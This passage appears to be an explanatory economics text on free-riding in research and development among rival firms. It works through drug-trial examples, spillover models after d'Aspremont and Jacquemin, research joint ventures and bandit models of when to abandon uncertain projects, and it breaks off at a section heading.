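# Free-riding on rivals' research and development in duopoly and oligopoly

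## What can one firm learn from a rival's research?

Free-riding on research and development (R&D) means doing less research because a rival's research provides part of the benefit for free. Economists study it mainly in duopolies, which have two sellers, and oligopolies, which have a handful, where each firm is large enough that its decisions change the others' profits. Firms in these industries can usually see much of what their competitors are trying through patent filings, scientific papers, company reports and public registers. Whether that leads them to do less research depends on what they gain from the rival's work and how much the rival's success would hurt them.

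Suppose two drug companies, A and B, are considering the same untried biological target, such as an enzyme that some tumours seem to need. The risky project is to test whether blocking the enzyme helps patients, which nobody yet knows. Each company also has a safe project with a known return, which is further work on an established drug. Company A starts a trial and B watches. A's trial can affect B in three ways, which are easy to confuse but have opposing effects.

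### News about whether the target works

If A's trial succeeds, B knows that the target is worth pursuing, and if it fails, B has a reason to doubt it. This is the learning externality, in which rivals learn from one firm's trials about whether a project can work. It exists even if B can't use any of A's molecules or data.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. Suppose both companies think the target is 50% likely to be feasible, and that a year's trial succeeds with probability 0.4 if the target is feasible and never succeeds if it is not. Company A runs its trial for a year without success. The probability that the target is infeasible and the trial fails is 0.5, and the probability that it is feasible and the trial fails is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The new belief that the target is feasible is therefore 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375. In general, if p is the old belief and q is the probability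 that a feasible project would have succeeded by now, the belief after a failure is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). After a success, the belief rises to 1.

A failed trial lowers B's belief by the same amount whether A or B ran it. The belief drops to about 0.26 if A fails two years running, and also if A and B each fail once in the same year. That is why Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) treat information as a public good in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Much later work on rival experimenters builds on their model. One of their examples is health authorities in different places that test the same new drug and draw on each other's results.

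On average, news of this kind leaves B's belief unchanged at 50%, since there is a 20% chance that it rises to 1 and an 80% chance that it falls to 0.375. B gains because it can act on the news. Suppose a successful drug is worth $100 million and a year's trial costs $18 million, including what the same staff and money would have earned on the safe project. Without any news, a trial next year is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 18 = $2 million to B. If B sees A's result first, it runs its trial only if A succeeded, when the trial is worth 0.4 × 100 − 18 = $22 million. A 20% chance of $22 million is worth $4.4 million, so watching A is worth an extra $2.4 million to B. The whole gain comes from the 80% chance that A fails, in which case B avoids a trial that would lose $3 million on average (0.375 × 0.4 × 100 − 18).

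*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) describes how drug companies reacted to a rival's failed cancer drug in 2018. Incyte announced the failure of a drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

### Results that the rival can use

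A's trial may also give B something it can use, such as a safe dose, a list of side effects, or a molecule that B's chemists can modify. The technical spillover is the part of a firm's research results that rivals can use without paying for it. It makes B's own trial cheaper or more likely to succeed, whereas the learning externality, which is news about feasibility, helps B decide whether to run a trial at all. A single journal article can provide both, which makes them hard to measure separately.

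In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) looked for such spillovers by linking drug candidates to molecularly similar drugs that companies developed later. Novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. Rivals can therefore build most on research into untried ideas, where the temptation to let somebody else go first is presumably strongest.

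In the example, suppose that if A succeeds, B can copy enough of A's trial design to raise its own yearly chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. B's trial is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 18 = $42 million. Since A has a 20% chance of success, A's trial is worth $8.4 million to B, before subtracting the $2 million B could have had anyway. The technical spillover adds $4 million.

### What a discovery does to the rival's profit

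The example so far assumes that B's drug is worth $100 million whatever A does. That is reasonable if the two drugs treat different diseases. If the firms sell to the same patients, A's success takes sales from B, or A's patent keeps B out of the market. The effect of one firm's discovery on another's profit is called the payoff externality.

How bad it is for B depends largely on patent law. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, use the search for an Alzheimer's drug as their example and model it as a race between two companies. The first breakthrough ends the race, and patent protection determines how the firms split its value. Each gets half if there is no protection, and the winner takes everything if protection is complete. The race also has a learning externality, because a competitor's long failure with a method is useful information about it.

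The payoff externality can be positive, because A's success makes B's drug more valuable if doctors prescribe the two together. If the drugs compete, A's failure is bad news about the target but leaves B with one fewer competitor. Success can also have mixed effects. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which a rival that completes an intermediate stage becomes harder to beat, but its progress also shows that the project may be easier than the firms had feared.

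### Adding up the three effects

The overall externality is how much a little more research by one firm changes the value of its rivals through all three channels combined. In the example, it is the change in B's value when A tests for one more year.

If the drugs treat different diseases, the total is $2.4 million from news and $4 million from usable results, so B is $6.4 million better off. Now put both drugs in the same market, and suppose that the second one to arrive is worth only $40 million. After a success by A, B's improved trial is worth 0.6 × 40 − 18 = $6 million. A 20% chance of that is $1.2 million, which is less than the $2 million that B could have expected if A had never started. The overall externality is now −$0.8 million. The dividing line is a second drug worth about $47 million: above that, B should be pleased that A is testing, and below it B would rather A had not.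 (The total is unambiguous, but how much of it belongs to each channel depends a little on the order in which one adds them, because usable results are worth less in a market that a rival has already taken.)

Katz and Ordover's *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (1990) gives a more general version for firms racing to a patent. W is what a firm gains by winning the race, and L is the change in its profit if the other firm wins, both compared with nobody winning. L is negative for close competitors but can be positive if the loser can imitate or buy a licence. If a little more research by A raises A's chance of winning by one percentage point, B receives L one percentage point more often, and B's own chance of winning changes by γ points. γ is negative if A's patents hinder B and positive if B can learn from A's progress. The effect on B is proportional to L + γW, so B gains if L/W + γ is positive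 and loses if it is negative.

This sum matters a great deal for policy because two firms that set their research budgets together consider their effect on each other, while firms that set them separately ignore it. Katz and Ordover show that joint decisions raise the incentive to do research if the sum is positive and lower it if the sum is negative. Strong patents and close competition make both terms negative, while weak patents and high leakage raise both.

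Theory alone can't determine which case is typical. Krieger's data on drug trials between 1997 and 2014 give some idea of the relative sizes of the effects, at least after a failure. They cover projects in phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. When a competitor abandoned a drug based on the same technology, the rate at which other companies dropped their own projects rose by 23%. When the failed drug was also aimed at the same disease, the rate more than doubled. The bad news about the technology evidently outweighed the good news about the market. A failure in the same disease with a different technology had no effect on average. Similar drugs might fail at about the same time for the same reasons, without any company learning from another, but the pattern held up in further checks on projects less likely to have been dropped anyway.

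### Why each company may wait for the other

This doesn't yet explain free-riding, which requires B to have a choice. Suppose again that the companies are developing drugs for different diseases, and that everything either one learns leaks to the other, so a success by either is worth the full $100 million to both. *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (2019) contains a game of this kind, with two firms in separate markets and complete spillover. For simplicity, A and B have only one year, and each decides at the start whether to test or wait.

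One trial succeeds with probability 0.2. If both companies run one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32. After subtracting $18 million from each company that runs a trial, the expected payoffs in millions of dollars are these:

| | B tests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 14, B gets 14 | A gets 2, B gets 20 |
| A waits | A gets 20, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

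A firm's best reply is the choice that earns it the most, given what the other firm does. If B tests, A's best reply is to wait, because waiting earns it $20 million and testing earns it $14 million. If B waits, A's best reply is to test, because testing earns it $2 million and waiting earns it nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. In one equilibrium here, A tests and B waits, and in another, B tests and A waits. Each firm would much rather be the one that waits. In both equilibria the two firms make $22 million in total, although they would make $28 million if both tested.

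In a third equilibrium, neither company knows what the other will do, and each tests with probability 1/4. This is worse than the other two equilibria. With probability 9/16 neither company tests, and the expected total is $10 million.

Each company's best choice depends on the cost of a trial. Below $12 million, each runs a trial whatever the other does, and above $20 million, each waits whatever the other does. In between, each wants to do the opposite of the other. At $22 million, for instance, neither runs a trial, although two trials would bring the pair $20 million in total. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, find the same three cases in a two-period game where only information passes between the players. Players with a poor safe alternative take the risky option whatever the other player does, players with a good one never take it, and those in between want to do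 the opposite of the other player.

Free-riding is an old problem that extends well beyond research. Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions under which members of a group are tempted to leave the work to others. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more than it gains by contributing, and one member's decision has little effect on what the rest do. The last condition fails when there are only two firms, which is a large part of what makes a duopoly different from a larger group. If firm B can convince firm A that it will not run a trial, A's best response is to run one, so a firm may gain by making its reluctance known.

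A firm can also learn from a rival without waiting for it. Krieger argues that drug companies have very little reason to wait, because strong patents, long development times and expensive trials make drug development a race. In such a race, competitors working on the same technology can even make a project more attractive, because their failures give a company more chances to stop early and save the rest of its money. The same leak that makes B wait in the table may help persuade B to start in a race.

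### Ways to cooperate

If A and B would do better by agreeing on their research, they could set their spending together, share their results, or sell together as well. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, compare the main combinations.

| Arrangement | Research spending | Research results | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Each firm decides | Only what leaks | Separate |
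| Research cartel | Firms decide together | Only what leaks | Separate |
| Competitive research joint venture | Each firm decides | Firms share everything | Separate |
| Joint venture that also sets spending | Firms decide together | Firms share everything | Separate |
| Full merger | One decision | Shared | Joint |

A and B in the payoff table are in effect a competitive research joint venture, because both see every result but each decides for itself whether to pay for a trial. Firms that share all their results still have a motive to wait, and it can be stronger than without sharing. Kamien and colleagues find that when the firms also compete in their product market, such a venture leads to less technological improvement and higher prices than independent research. If A and B also set their spending together, they would choose two trials and collect the $28 million. A full merger would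 add nothing here, since the drugs treat different diseases. If the drugs treated the same disease, a merger would also end competition between the firms, which is the usual objection to merging.

These agreements are all made before the research takes place. A company can also cooperate afterwards by licensing a patent to its rival. If the patent is strong enough to prevent copying, the licence fee pays the company for some of the knowledge that its rival would otherwise get for free.

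How much research firms do when they compete or cooperate, and when cooperation works better, depends on how much of their research leaks to rivals and on whether the overall externality is positive or negative. Economists first worked this out for firms that choose their research spending once. If a project might fail, firms must also decide when to give up, which raises the question of whether rivals who can watch each other's trials give up too early or try too little along the way. Whether people in laboratory experiments and companies in real markets hold back as the theory predicts is an empirical question.

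## Do competitors or partners do more research when results leak?

Companies A and B did not know whether their target would work, but much of the economics of leaking research leaves out that uncertainty. In these models, every firm's research succeeds to some extent, rivals get part of the results for free, and firms choose only how much research to do. This removes the learning externality, which makes it easier to see how the technical spillover and the payoff externality work against each other.

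Most of this work starts from a short article by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. At the time, competing technology companies were doing research together in programmes such as Europe's ESPRIT while still selling against each other. The article gave an example in which such partners do more research than they would as rivals, even though they no longer duplicate each other's work.

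### Two firms that can lower their costs

Two firms make the same product. If they sell Q units in total, the price is a − bQ. Each firm starts with a cost of A per unit, which is less than a. If a firm does an amount x of research, its own unit cost falls by x and its rival's falls by βx. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the technical spillover. If the rival does an amount y, the firm's unit cost is therefore A − x − βy. Research costs γx²/2, so each further dollar off the unit cost is more expensive than the last. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in Katz and Ordover's formula.)

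The firms choose their research first, see what the other has done, and then choose how much to produce. The way to solve such a game is to start at the end. In the second stage each firm picks the output that earns it the most given the other's output, which economists call Cournot competition. If a firm's unit cost is c and its rival's is d, it produces (a − 2c + d)/3b. A dollar off its own cost therefore raises its output twice as much as a dollar off the rival's cost lowers it. Putting in the two unit costs gives

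q = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y] / 3b.

The firm's profit is bq² − γx²/2, so for a given amount of its own research, x, anything that raises its output, q, also raises its profit. The rival's research, y, affects q with weight 2β − 1. Each unit of y lowers the firm's own cost by β, which counts double in q, and lowers the rival's cost by 1, which counts once against the firm. The overall externality is therefore positive exactly when β is above one half.

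The threshold is the same for any number of Cournot firms. With n firms, a firm's output is proportional to a, minus n times its own unit cost, plus the sum of its rivals' unit costs. If one rival does one more unit of research, the firm's own cost falls by β, which adds nβ to this expression. The rival's cost falls by 1, which subtracts 1, and the other n − 2 firms' costs each fall by β, which subtracts (n − 2)β. The total change is nβ − 1 − (n − 2)β = 2β − 1, which does not depend on n.

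The threshold does change if the products differ. Suppose a rival's sales lower a firm's price only θ times as much as the firm's own sales do. The same steps then give 2β − θ, so the threshold is θ/2. For drugs that treat different diseases, θ is 0, so a firm gains from a rival's research if any of it leaks. If two firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the threshold rises to θ/(2 − θ²). With θ at 0.8, that is 0.59 instead of 0.4. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, worked out a general version for both kinds of competition, in which the case for cooperation depends on product differences and the number of firms as well as on the leak.

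### How much research each pair does

A competitor considers only its own profit. One more unit of research raises bq² by 2q(2 − β)/3 and costs γx, and the firm stops when the two are equal. Both firms do the same, so y = x, and solving for x gives

competitors: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

Partners in a research cartel choose the research that maximises their combined profit and then compete over sales as before. Each partner now counts the other's gain as well, which adds 2β − 1 to the weight of 2 − β. The sum is 1 + β, and the result is

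partners: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, and those are equal when β is one half.

Suppose, for example, that a is $200, A is $100, and the price falls by $1 for every thousand units sold, so b = 1. Let γ = 2, so that a firm spends x² thousand dollars to take x dollars off its own unit cost.

| Spillover β | Competitors' research, each | Partners' research, each | Price with competitors | Price with partners |
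|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 | $114 | $125 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | $111 | $111 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 | $114 | $80 |

When nothing leaks, the partners do less than half as much research as the competitors. Each firm's research would mostly take customers from the other, so they agree to do little. They earn $1.25 million each instead of $1.02 million, but customers are worse off. When everything leaks, the partners do almost three times as much research as the competitors. They earn $2 million each instead of $1.63 million, and the price is $34 lower. So the partners always gain, but customers gain only when the spillover is large.

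The competitors' research halves as β goes from 0 to 1. I think it is a bit loose to put this decline down to free-riding, as *Research among Copycats* (Smrkolj and Wagener, 2014) does and as is usual. When everything leaks, a firm's best reply to research y by its rival is (100 + y)/8, so it does slightly more when the rival does more. This is because the rival's results have made it a bigger producer, which gains more from a lower unit cost. The firm holds back because its own research helps the rival as much as itself. When nothing leaks, the best reply is 0.4 × (100 − y), so a firm does less when its rival does more, but only because the rival is taking its customers. Free-riding in the strict sense requires one firm's research to replace the other's, and whether it does depends on how the leak works.

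### What would be best for everyone

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered two benchmarks. One is a full merger. The other is a planner who chooses research and output so as to maximise the total gain to customers and firms.

If β is above one half, the planner does the most research, followed by the merged firm, the partners and the competitors. The merged firm does more than the partners because it faces no competition afterwards and keeps more of the benefit. It also restricts sales, so the planner produces the most, followed by the partners (who cooperate only on research), the competitors and the merged firm. A footnote gives an exception to this order. When β is 1, the merged firm produces less than the competitors only if bγ is above 8/3. In the example bγ is 2, so the merged firm would sell 100,000 units, compared with 86,000 for the competitors and 120,000 for the partners.

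The original article wrongly ranked the merged firm second for research, ahead of the competitors, when the spillover β is 0.4 or less. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) traced the error to an inverted inequality. The merged firm does more research than the competitors only if 4.5(1 + β) is greater than 4(2 − β), which requires β above about 0.41. Below that, the competitors rank second on both research and output. In the example with no leak, the planner cuts the unit cost by $33.30, the competitors by $28.60, the merged firm by $14.30 and the partners by $12.50.

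The correction removes the case for merging when little research leaks. Ordinary competition is then better on both counts, and a regulator has reason to allow joint research only when much of it would leak anyway.

Even then, the partners do too little research. Suzumura's (1992) *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers* extended the comparison to many firms and more general demand. It used a more modest benchmark, the best research level that a regulator could impose while leaving the firms to compete over sales. With large spillovers, both competitors and partners fall short of it. With no spillovers, the partners still fall short, but the competitors may exceed it. In the linear example with no spillovers, two competitors happen to match the benchmark exactly, and three or more do too much.

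### Sharing the results without sharing the bill

The partners discussed so far set their budgets together and share only what leaks. In a competitive research joint venture, firms set their budgets separately and share all their research. Kamien and colleagues found that this arrangement slows technical improvement. In their model, research spending spills over rather than results. A firm's progress depends on its own spending plus β times its rival's, with diminishing returns to the total.

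Their approach fits the example if a firm backed by a total of S thousand dollars of research cuts its unit cost by √S dollars. Without leaks, this is the same technology as before.

| Arrangement | Spending per firm | Fall in unit cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, nothing leaks | $816,000 | $28.60 | $114 |
| Separate budgets, half leaks | $267,000 | $20.00 | $120 |
| Competitive joint venture, everything shared | $78,000 | $12.50 | $125 |
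| Joint venture that also sets spending | $408,000 | $28.60 | $114 |

In the competitive joint venture, each firm's costs depend only on the two firms' combined research spending. A's best reply is to bring the total to $156,000, so if B spends $100,000, A adds $56,000, and if B spends the full amount, A spends nothing. This is pure free-riding, as with the two drug companies deciding whether to run a trial. The total is also small because each firm compares the full cost of a dollar with only its own half of the benefit.

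Setting the budgets together removes both problems. The firms' total budget rises to $816,000, and they get the same cost reduction as two competitors who keep their results secret and spend twice as much in total. Kamien and colleagues found that sharing all results and setting budgets jointly gives the highest combined gain to customers and firms under Cournot competition, and in most cases when firms compete on price.

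Spence's *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984) pointed out that leakage weakens each firm's incentive to do research but also lowers what the whole industry has to spend for a given improvement. If a government subsidy can restore the incentive, an industry with large spillovers can do very well. Firms can also restore it without public money by setting their research budgets jointly.

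Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, studied firms that agree to share both the costs and the results of a project before they start. Industry-wide agreements tend to be good for society if the firms don't compete closely, their results would leak anyway, they can share a lot, and the research is basic. Katz also found that innovation falls when firms license their discoveries to each other without royalties, because they lack an incentive to pay for research, as in a competitive joint venture.

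Firms in an industry should not necessarily all join the same venture. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) describes circumstances in which splitting an industry-wide venture into rival ones lowers prices. In those cases, exactly two ventures work best. A single venture also gives competitors regular, legal occasions to meet, which Hinloopen warns they may use to fix prices.

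### Is the model right about research?

In both models of the leak, partners overtake competitors in research at a spillover of one half, at least among firms that end up equal, but many of the models' other results differ. In the 1988 model, leakage lowers competitors' unit costs up to β = 0.5, because the results they receive outweigh the research they stop doing. In the model of Kamien and colleagues, every increase in leakage makes competitors' technology worse, as the second table shows. The two models would therefore lead to different advice on how strict patents should be.

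Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, compared the two models and concluded that the 1988 version is of doubtful validity when spillovers are large. In the example, when β is 1, the two partners spend $1.6 million each and take $80 off the unit cost. If they gave the whole $3.2 million to one laboratory, it would take off only $56.60. Split between four laboratories that share everything, the same money would take off $113, which is more than the product originally cost to make. The 1988 model lets firms escape diminishing returns by dividing their money among more laboratories. That might be reasonable if each laboratory discovered something different, but rivals working on the same problem will often find the same things. So the 40.0 in the first table is probably much too high, though the partners still lead the competitors in the other model.

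Khazabi and Quyen (2011), in *R&D Spillovers, Innovation, and Entry*, add that a quadratic research cost puts no limit on how far the unit cost can fall. Oddly, it also implies that firms with higher initial costs do less research, although they have more room to improve.

In a 1990 comment, Henriques questioned whether two firms would ever settle on the equal amounts in the formulas. If nothing leaks and research is half as expensive as in the example (γ = 1), the formula gives a cost reduction of $80 for each competitor. But if one firm cuts its cost by $81, the other's best reply is $76, and the first firm's best reply to that is $96. The gap keeps growing until one firm does all the research and drives the other out of the market. With γ = 2, as in the example, such disturbances die out.

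Tesoriere (2009) showed in *Endogenous Asymmetry and Cooperative R&D in Linear Duopoly with Spillovers* that identical competitors can end up unequal in equilibrium if and only if research is productive enough relative to the benefits of imitation. Leakage keeps the firms alike, since a firm that can copy its rival can't fall far behind.

Partners may also prefer to do unequal amounts of research, as Salant and Shaffer pointed out in 1998. When no results leak and γ = 2, the partners earn $2.5 million together if each cuts its cost by $12.50. They earn the same if one cuts its cost by $25 and the other does no research. If research is any cheaper, they earn more by being unequal, because most of the output can then come from the firm with the lower cost. The comparison between equal competitors and equal partners is therefore least reliable when research is cheap and little of it leaks.

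### Firms that choose what to share, and with whom

The most criticized assumption is that β is fixed. Grunfeld objects that firms in the 1988 model receive knowledge without any effort, like "manna from heaven", in Kamien and Zang's phrase. In reality, a firm may need its own scientists to understand what a rival has found. Economists call the ability to understand and use others' research absorptive capacity. The need for it weakens free-riding, because a firm that stops doing research also loses part of what it could have copied.

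d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum already suggested treating the spillover as something to explain. They expected basic research to leak more than applied work, and standardised products to leak more than differentiated ones. Members of a cooperative agreement would also share more than outsiders do.

*Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates* (Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders, 2003) models a research cartel that chooses both how much its members spend and how much they share. It finds that the members would essentially always choose to share either as much as possible or as little as possible. In the linear model, partners whose production costs stay equal always earn more by sharing more. Secrecy can be more profitable only if one partner ends up with lower production costs than the other.

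Even without an agreement, managers may give some weight to competitors' profits when the same investors own shares in several competing firms, which amounts to partial cooperation. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, found that more overlapping ownership raises both research and output if spillovers are high enough and lowers both if they are low enough. In between, firms do more research but sell less, so customers can lose from this partial cooperation even though it increases research.

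Leakage also affects how many firms enter a market. Khazabi and Quyen let firms enter freely and use the same kind of leakage as Kamien and colleagues. When little leaks, a limited number of firms enter and all do the same amount of research. At intermediate levels, some firms do research while others enter only to copy it. When a lot leaks, an unlimited number of firms enter and none do any research. Welfare is highest somewhere in the intermediate range, where some firms free-ride.

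Most of these models have a single β for the whole industry, but a firm often shares research with some rivals and not with others. In the network model of Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (2026), each pair of firms decides whether to form a link. Linked firms use all of each other's research, and unlinked firms use none of it. With four equally productive firms, a firm without partners raises its output by 4/5 of a unit for each unit of research, but a firm linked to all three others raises it by only 1/5, because their costs fall too. Every link therefore weakens the incentive to do research. Goyal and Moraga-González had already shown that identical firms can still all end up linked to each other, although fewer links would be better for society.

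Heydari and colleagues let firms differ in how productive their research is. If two linked firms have the same other partners, they end up with the same production cost and sales. The more productive firm does more of the research, pays more for it and earns less. If the productivity gap is large enough, the more productive firm drops the weaker one, and firms tend to cluster with others like themselves.

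In simulations with six firms, this clustering gives higher welfare than a network in which all the firms are linked. Making the weaker firms better at research can therefore reduce welfare, because the strong firms then accept them as partners, all the firms share with each other, and each does less research. These results are for small networks with two types of firm, so they show that the problem can arise but not how often.

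Hsieh, König and Liu (2025), in *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks*, also let firms choose both their research and their partners, and develop a way to estimate such a model for large networks. They find that a government can do better by subsidising particular collaborations than by subsidising all of them equally, and that the gain in welfare can be up to five times the cost of the subsidy. Some links evidently matter much more than others, a difference that a single β would not capture.

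The other recent change is to follow firms over time. Smrkolj and Wagener modelled two firms that may start with different costs, do research for as long as they like, and can leave the market. Leakage often helps the firm that is behind, as economists had generally expected. But when the leader's costs are already low, further research helps the laggard more than the leader, so the leader does little. The laggard then has little to copy, and may find it harder to catch up than if less had leaked. Strong protection against copying encourages research most in the early stages of a technology, when each firm tries to secure its place in the market.

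*R&D Competition and Cooperation with Distance-Dependent Spillovers* (2026) extends this by letting the size of the leak depend on the distance between the firms. The accompanying code calculates how much research the firms do at each point, both when they compete and when they cooperate, and the path of their costs. Whether they should cooperate could then change as one of them pulls ahead, whereas in the 1988 model the answer is fixed.

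## How long is an uncertain project worth pursuing?

Companies A and B might be working on a project that can't succeed, unlike the firms in the models that follow d'Aspremont and Jacquemin. When they should give up depends on how valuable the results of another year of trials would be, and on how many firms can use them.

### Slot machines and oil fields

Economists compare deciding how long to pursue an uncertain project to choosing between two slot machines, or one-armed bandits. One pays a known amount. The other may pay more or nothing at all, and the gambler can learn which only by playing it. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv write in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024) that Thompson was probably the first to pose the problem, in a 1933 article about clinical trials.

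In the version by Keller and colleagues, each of N firms has one unit of resources, say a research team, which it can divide in any proportion between a safe project and a risky one. A team on the safe project earns s per year. If the risky project is infeasible, a team working on it never earns anything. If it is feasible, each team on it succeeds at random times, on average λ times per year, and earns an average of g per year from these successes. Since g is larger than s, every firm would choose the risky project if it knew the project was feasible.

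The firms can move resources into or out of the risky project at any time at no cost. They see each other's actions and results, so they always share the same belief p that the project is feasible. One firm's success doesn't affect another firm's potential earnings or the quality of that firm's research, so the only externality is learning. Keller and colleagues mention oil companies that can either explore a new area or keep working an old one. After the first find in the new area, they all know it is worth drilling there. Drugs for different diseases that depend on the same target would also fit, as long as the firms can't use each other's results.

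Suppose a team earns $1 million a year on the safe project (s = 1) and would earn an average of $2 million a year on the risky one if it is feasible (g = 2). A feasible project produces a success every two years on average (λ = 0.5), so each success is worth $4 million. The firms discount future money at 10% a year (r = 0.1) and initially believe the risky project has a 50% chance of being feasible.

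### How the belief changes

Let K be the resources that all firms together are putting into the risky project at a given moment. This is the intensity of experimentation. During a very short time dt, a feasible project gives one of the firms a success with probability Kλdt. Putting this in place of q in the earlier formula for the belief after a failed trial, p(1 − q)/(1 − pq), gives

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt.

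As long as no firm succeeds, the belief falls, twice as fast with two teams as with one. It falls fastest at 0.5, when the firms are most uncertain. With one team at work in the example, it drops from 0.5 to 0.38 after a year and 0.27 after two. The first success by any firm raises the belief to 1, and every firm then puts all its resources into the risky project.

The falling belief is easier to follow as odds. A belief of 1/7 that the project is feasible means odds of 1 to 6, or 1/6. Each year that one team works without success multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^(−λ), about 0.61 here.

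In practice, a first success rarely proves that a project is good. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) lets bad projects succeed occasionally too. If they did so 0.1 times a year in the example, a success at a belief of 0.3 would raise the belief to 0.68 instead of 1, and it would then start falling again. In the other model covered by the survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016), a bad project causes costly breakdowns at random times. The belief therefore rises as long as nothing happens, and partners who have started such a project stop only if a breakdown occurs.

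### When a single firm should give up

A firm that cared only about its current income would give up the risky project when its expected earnings from it, gp, fell to s. This happens at a belief of s/g, the myopic cut-off. In the example the cut-off is 0.5, so this firm would have no reason to prefer the risky project even at the start.

A firm that looks ahead continues well below that point, because a success would be useful for years. At belief p, staying on the risky project costs the firm s − gp per year in lost income, or 1 − 2p in millions of dollars. The chance of a first success is λp per year, or 0.5p. A success raises the firm's income from $1 million to $2 million a year forever, and the extra million a year is worth $10 million at a 10% discount rate. The chance of success is therefore worth 0.5p × 10 = 5p per year, in millions of dollars. The firm should stop when 1 − 2p = 5p,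 which gives a belief of 1/7, or about 0.143. The calculation leaves out the fall in belief when no success comes, because at this point the firm is about to stop anyway.

At beliefs between 0.5 and 0.143, the firm loses income on average to learn whether the project is feasible, and accepts this only because it has no cheaper way of finding out. Lizzeri and colleagues work out what changes if some of the news arrives whatever the firm does. Suppose a university runs the same trials at the same pace, publishes the results, and will continue for as long as it takes. If the project is feasible, the university's news is worth $8.3 million to the firm, so finding out for itself is worth only $1.7 million more. By their formula, the firm stops its own trials at a belief of 0.353 instead of 0.143, and resumes if the university succeeds.

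### Why partners should go on for longer

Suppose two firms choose the plan that maximises their combined value (the joint optimum). A team on the risky project still costs 1 − 2p a year, but a success is now worth $10 million to each firm. They should stop when 1 − 2p = 10p, at a belief of 1/12, or 0.083. For five firms, the condition is 1 − 2p = 25p and the cut-off is 1/27, or 0.037.

At a belief of 0.1, for instance, one team's work on the risky project costs $0.8 million a year and produces news worth $0.5 million a year to each firm. Two partners would continue because the news is worth $1 million a year to them together, while a firm on its own would stop. Rivals would also stop, because each counts only its own $0.5 million even though the news reaches both.

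The general formula for the cut-off belief of N firms acting together is

p = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs], where μ = r/λ.

The average wait for a success on a feasible project is 1/λ years, so μ is roughly the interest over that wait. In the example, the wait is two years and the interest rate is 10%, so μ is 0.2. A myopic firm stops when the odds that the project is feasible have fallen to s/(g − s), which is 1 in the example. Firms that look ahead stop when the odds have fallen to μ/(μ + N) times that level. In the example, these odds are 1/6 for one firm, 1/11 for two and 1/26 for five.

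So firms should pursue the uncertain project longer if the safe project pays less, they are more patient, successes come faster, or more firms take part. Keller and colleagues show that, for a given g, N partners face the same problem as one firm that learns N times as fast, so the last two conditions have the same effect.

### How much research that adds up to

The amount of experimentation is the intensity added up over time until the firms give up. It is measured in firm-years, where one firm-year is one firm's full resources for one year. Each firm-year without a success lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by λ, so the amount equals the total fall in the log odds divided by λ. In the example, a lone firm without a success gives up when the odds have fallen from 1 to 1/6, which takes (ln 6)/0.5 = 3.6 firm-years.

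| Firms acting together | Cut-off belief | Amount if nobody succeeds | Time until they give up | Chance of abandoning a feasible project | Value per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 3.6 firm-years | 3.6 years | 1/6 | $12.9 million |
| 2 | 0.083 | 4.8 firm-years | 2.4 years | 1/11 | $13.6 million |
| 5 | 0.037 | 6.5 firm-years | 1.3 years | 1/26 | $14.2 million |

The last column is the present value of a firm's expected earnings. A firm that never left the safe project would have $10 million, and one that could learn the truth immediately, for free, would have $15 million. Five partners gain most of that $5 million difference because they share the cost of finding out and finish quickly. Firms that choose their research separately can't do better on average than the joint optimum, so these figures are the benchmark for measuring how much they lose by free-riding.

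The firms abandon a feasible project if it produces no success during all those firm-years. The chance of this is the cut-off odds divided by the starting odds, so it equals the cut-off odds here only because the firms start at even odds. A lone firm that started with a belief of 0.8 would keep going for up to 6.4 firm-years and would abandon a feasible project one time in 24.

A lone firm that gives up on a feasible project one time in six is still making the right decision, given what it knows. It could make this mistake less often only by spending more on projects that are probably dead ends. Rothschild described such mistakes in 1974, in the article that brought bandit problems into economics. A company dropping a project that later turns out to work is therefore weak evidence of free-riding. To show free-riding, one would have to establish that firms make this mistake more often than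 they would in the joint optimum, which is hard without knowing what they believed at the time.

### Full effort, then none

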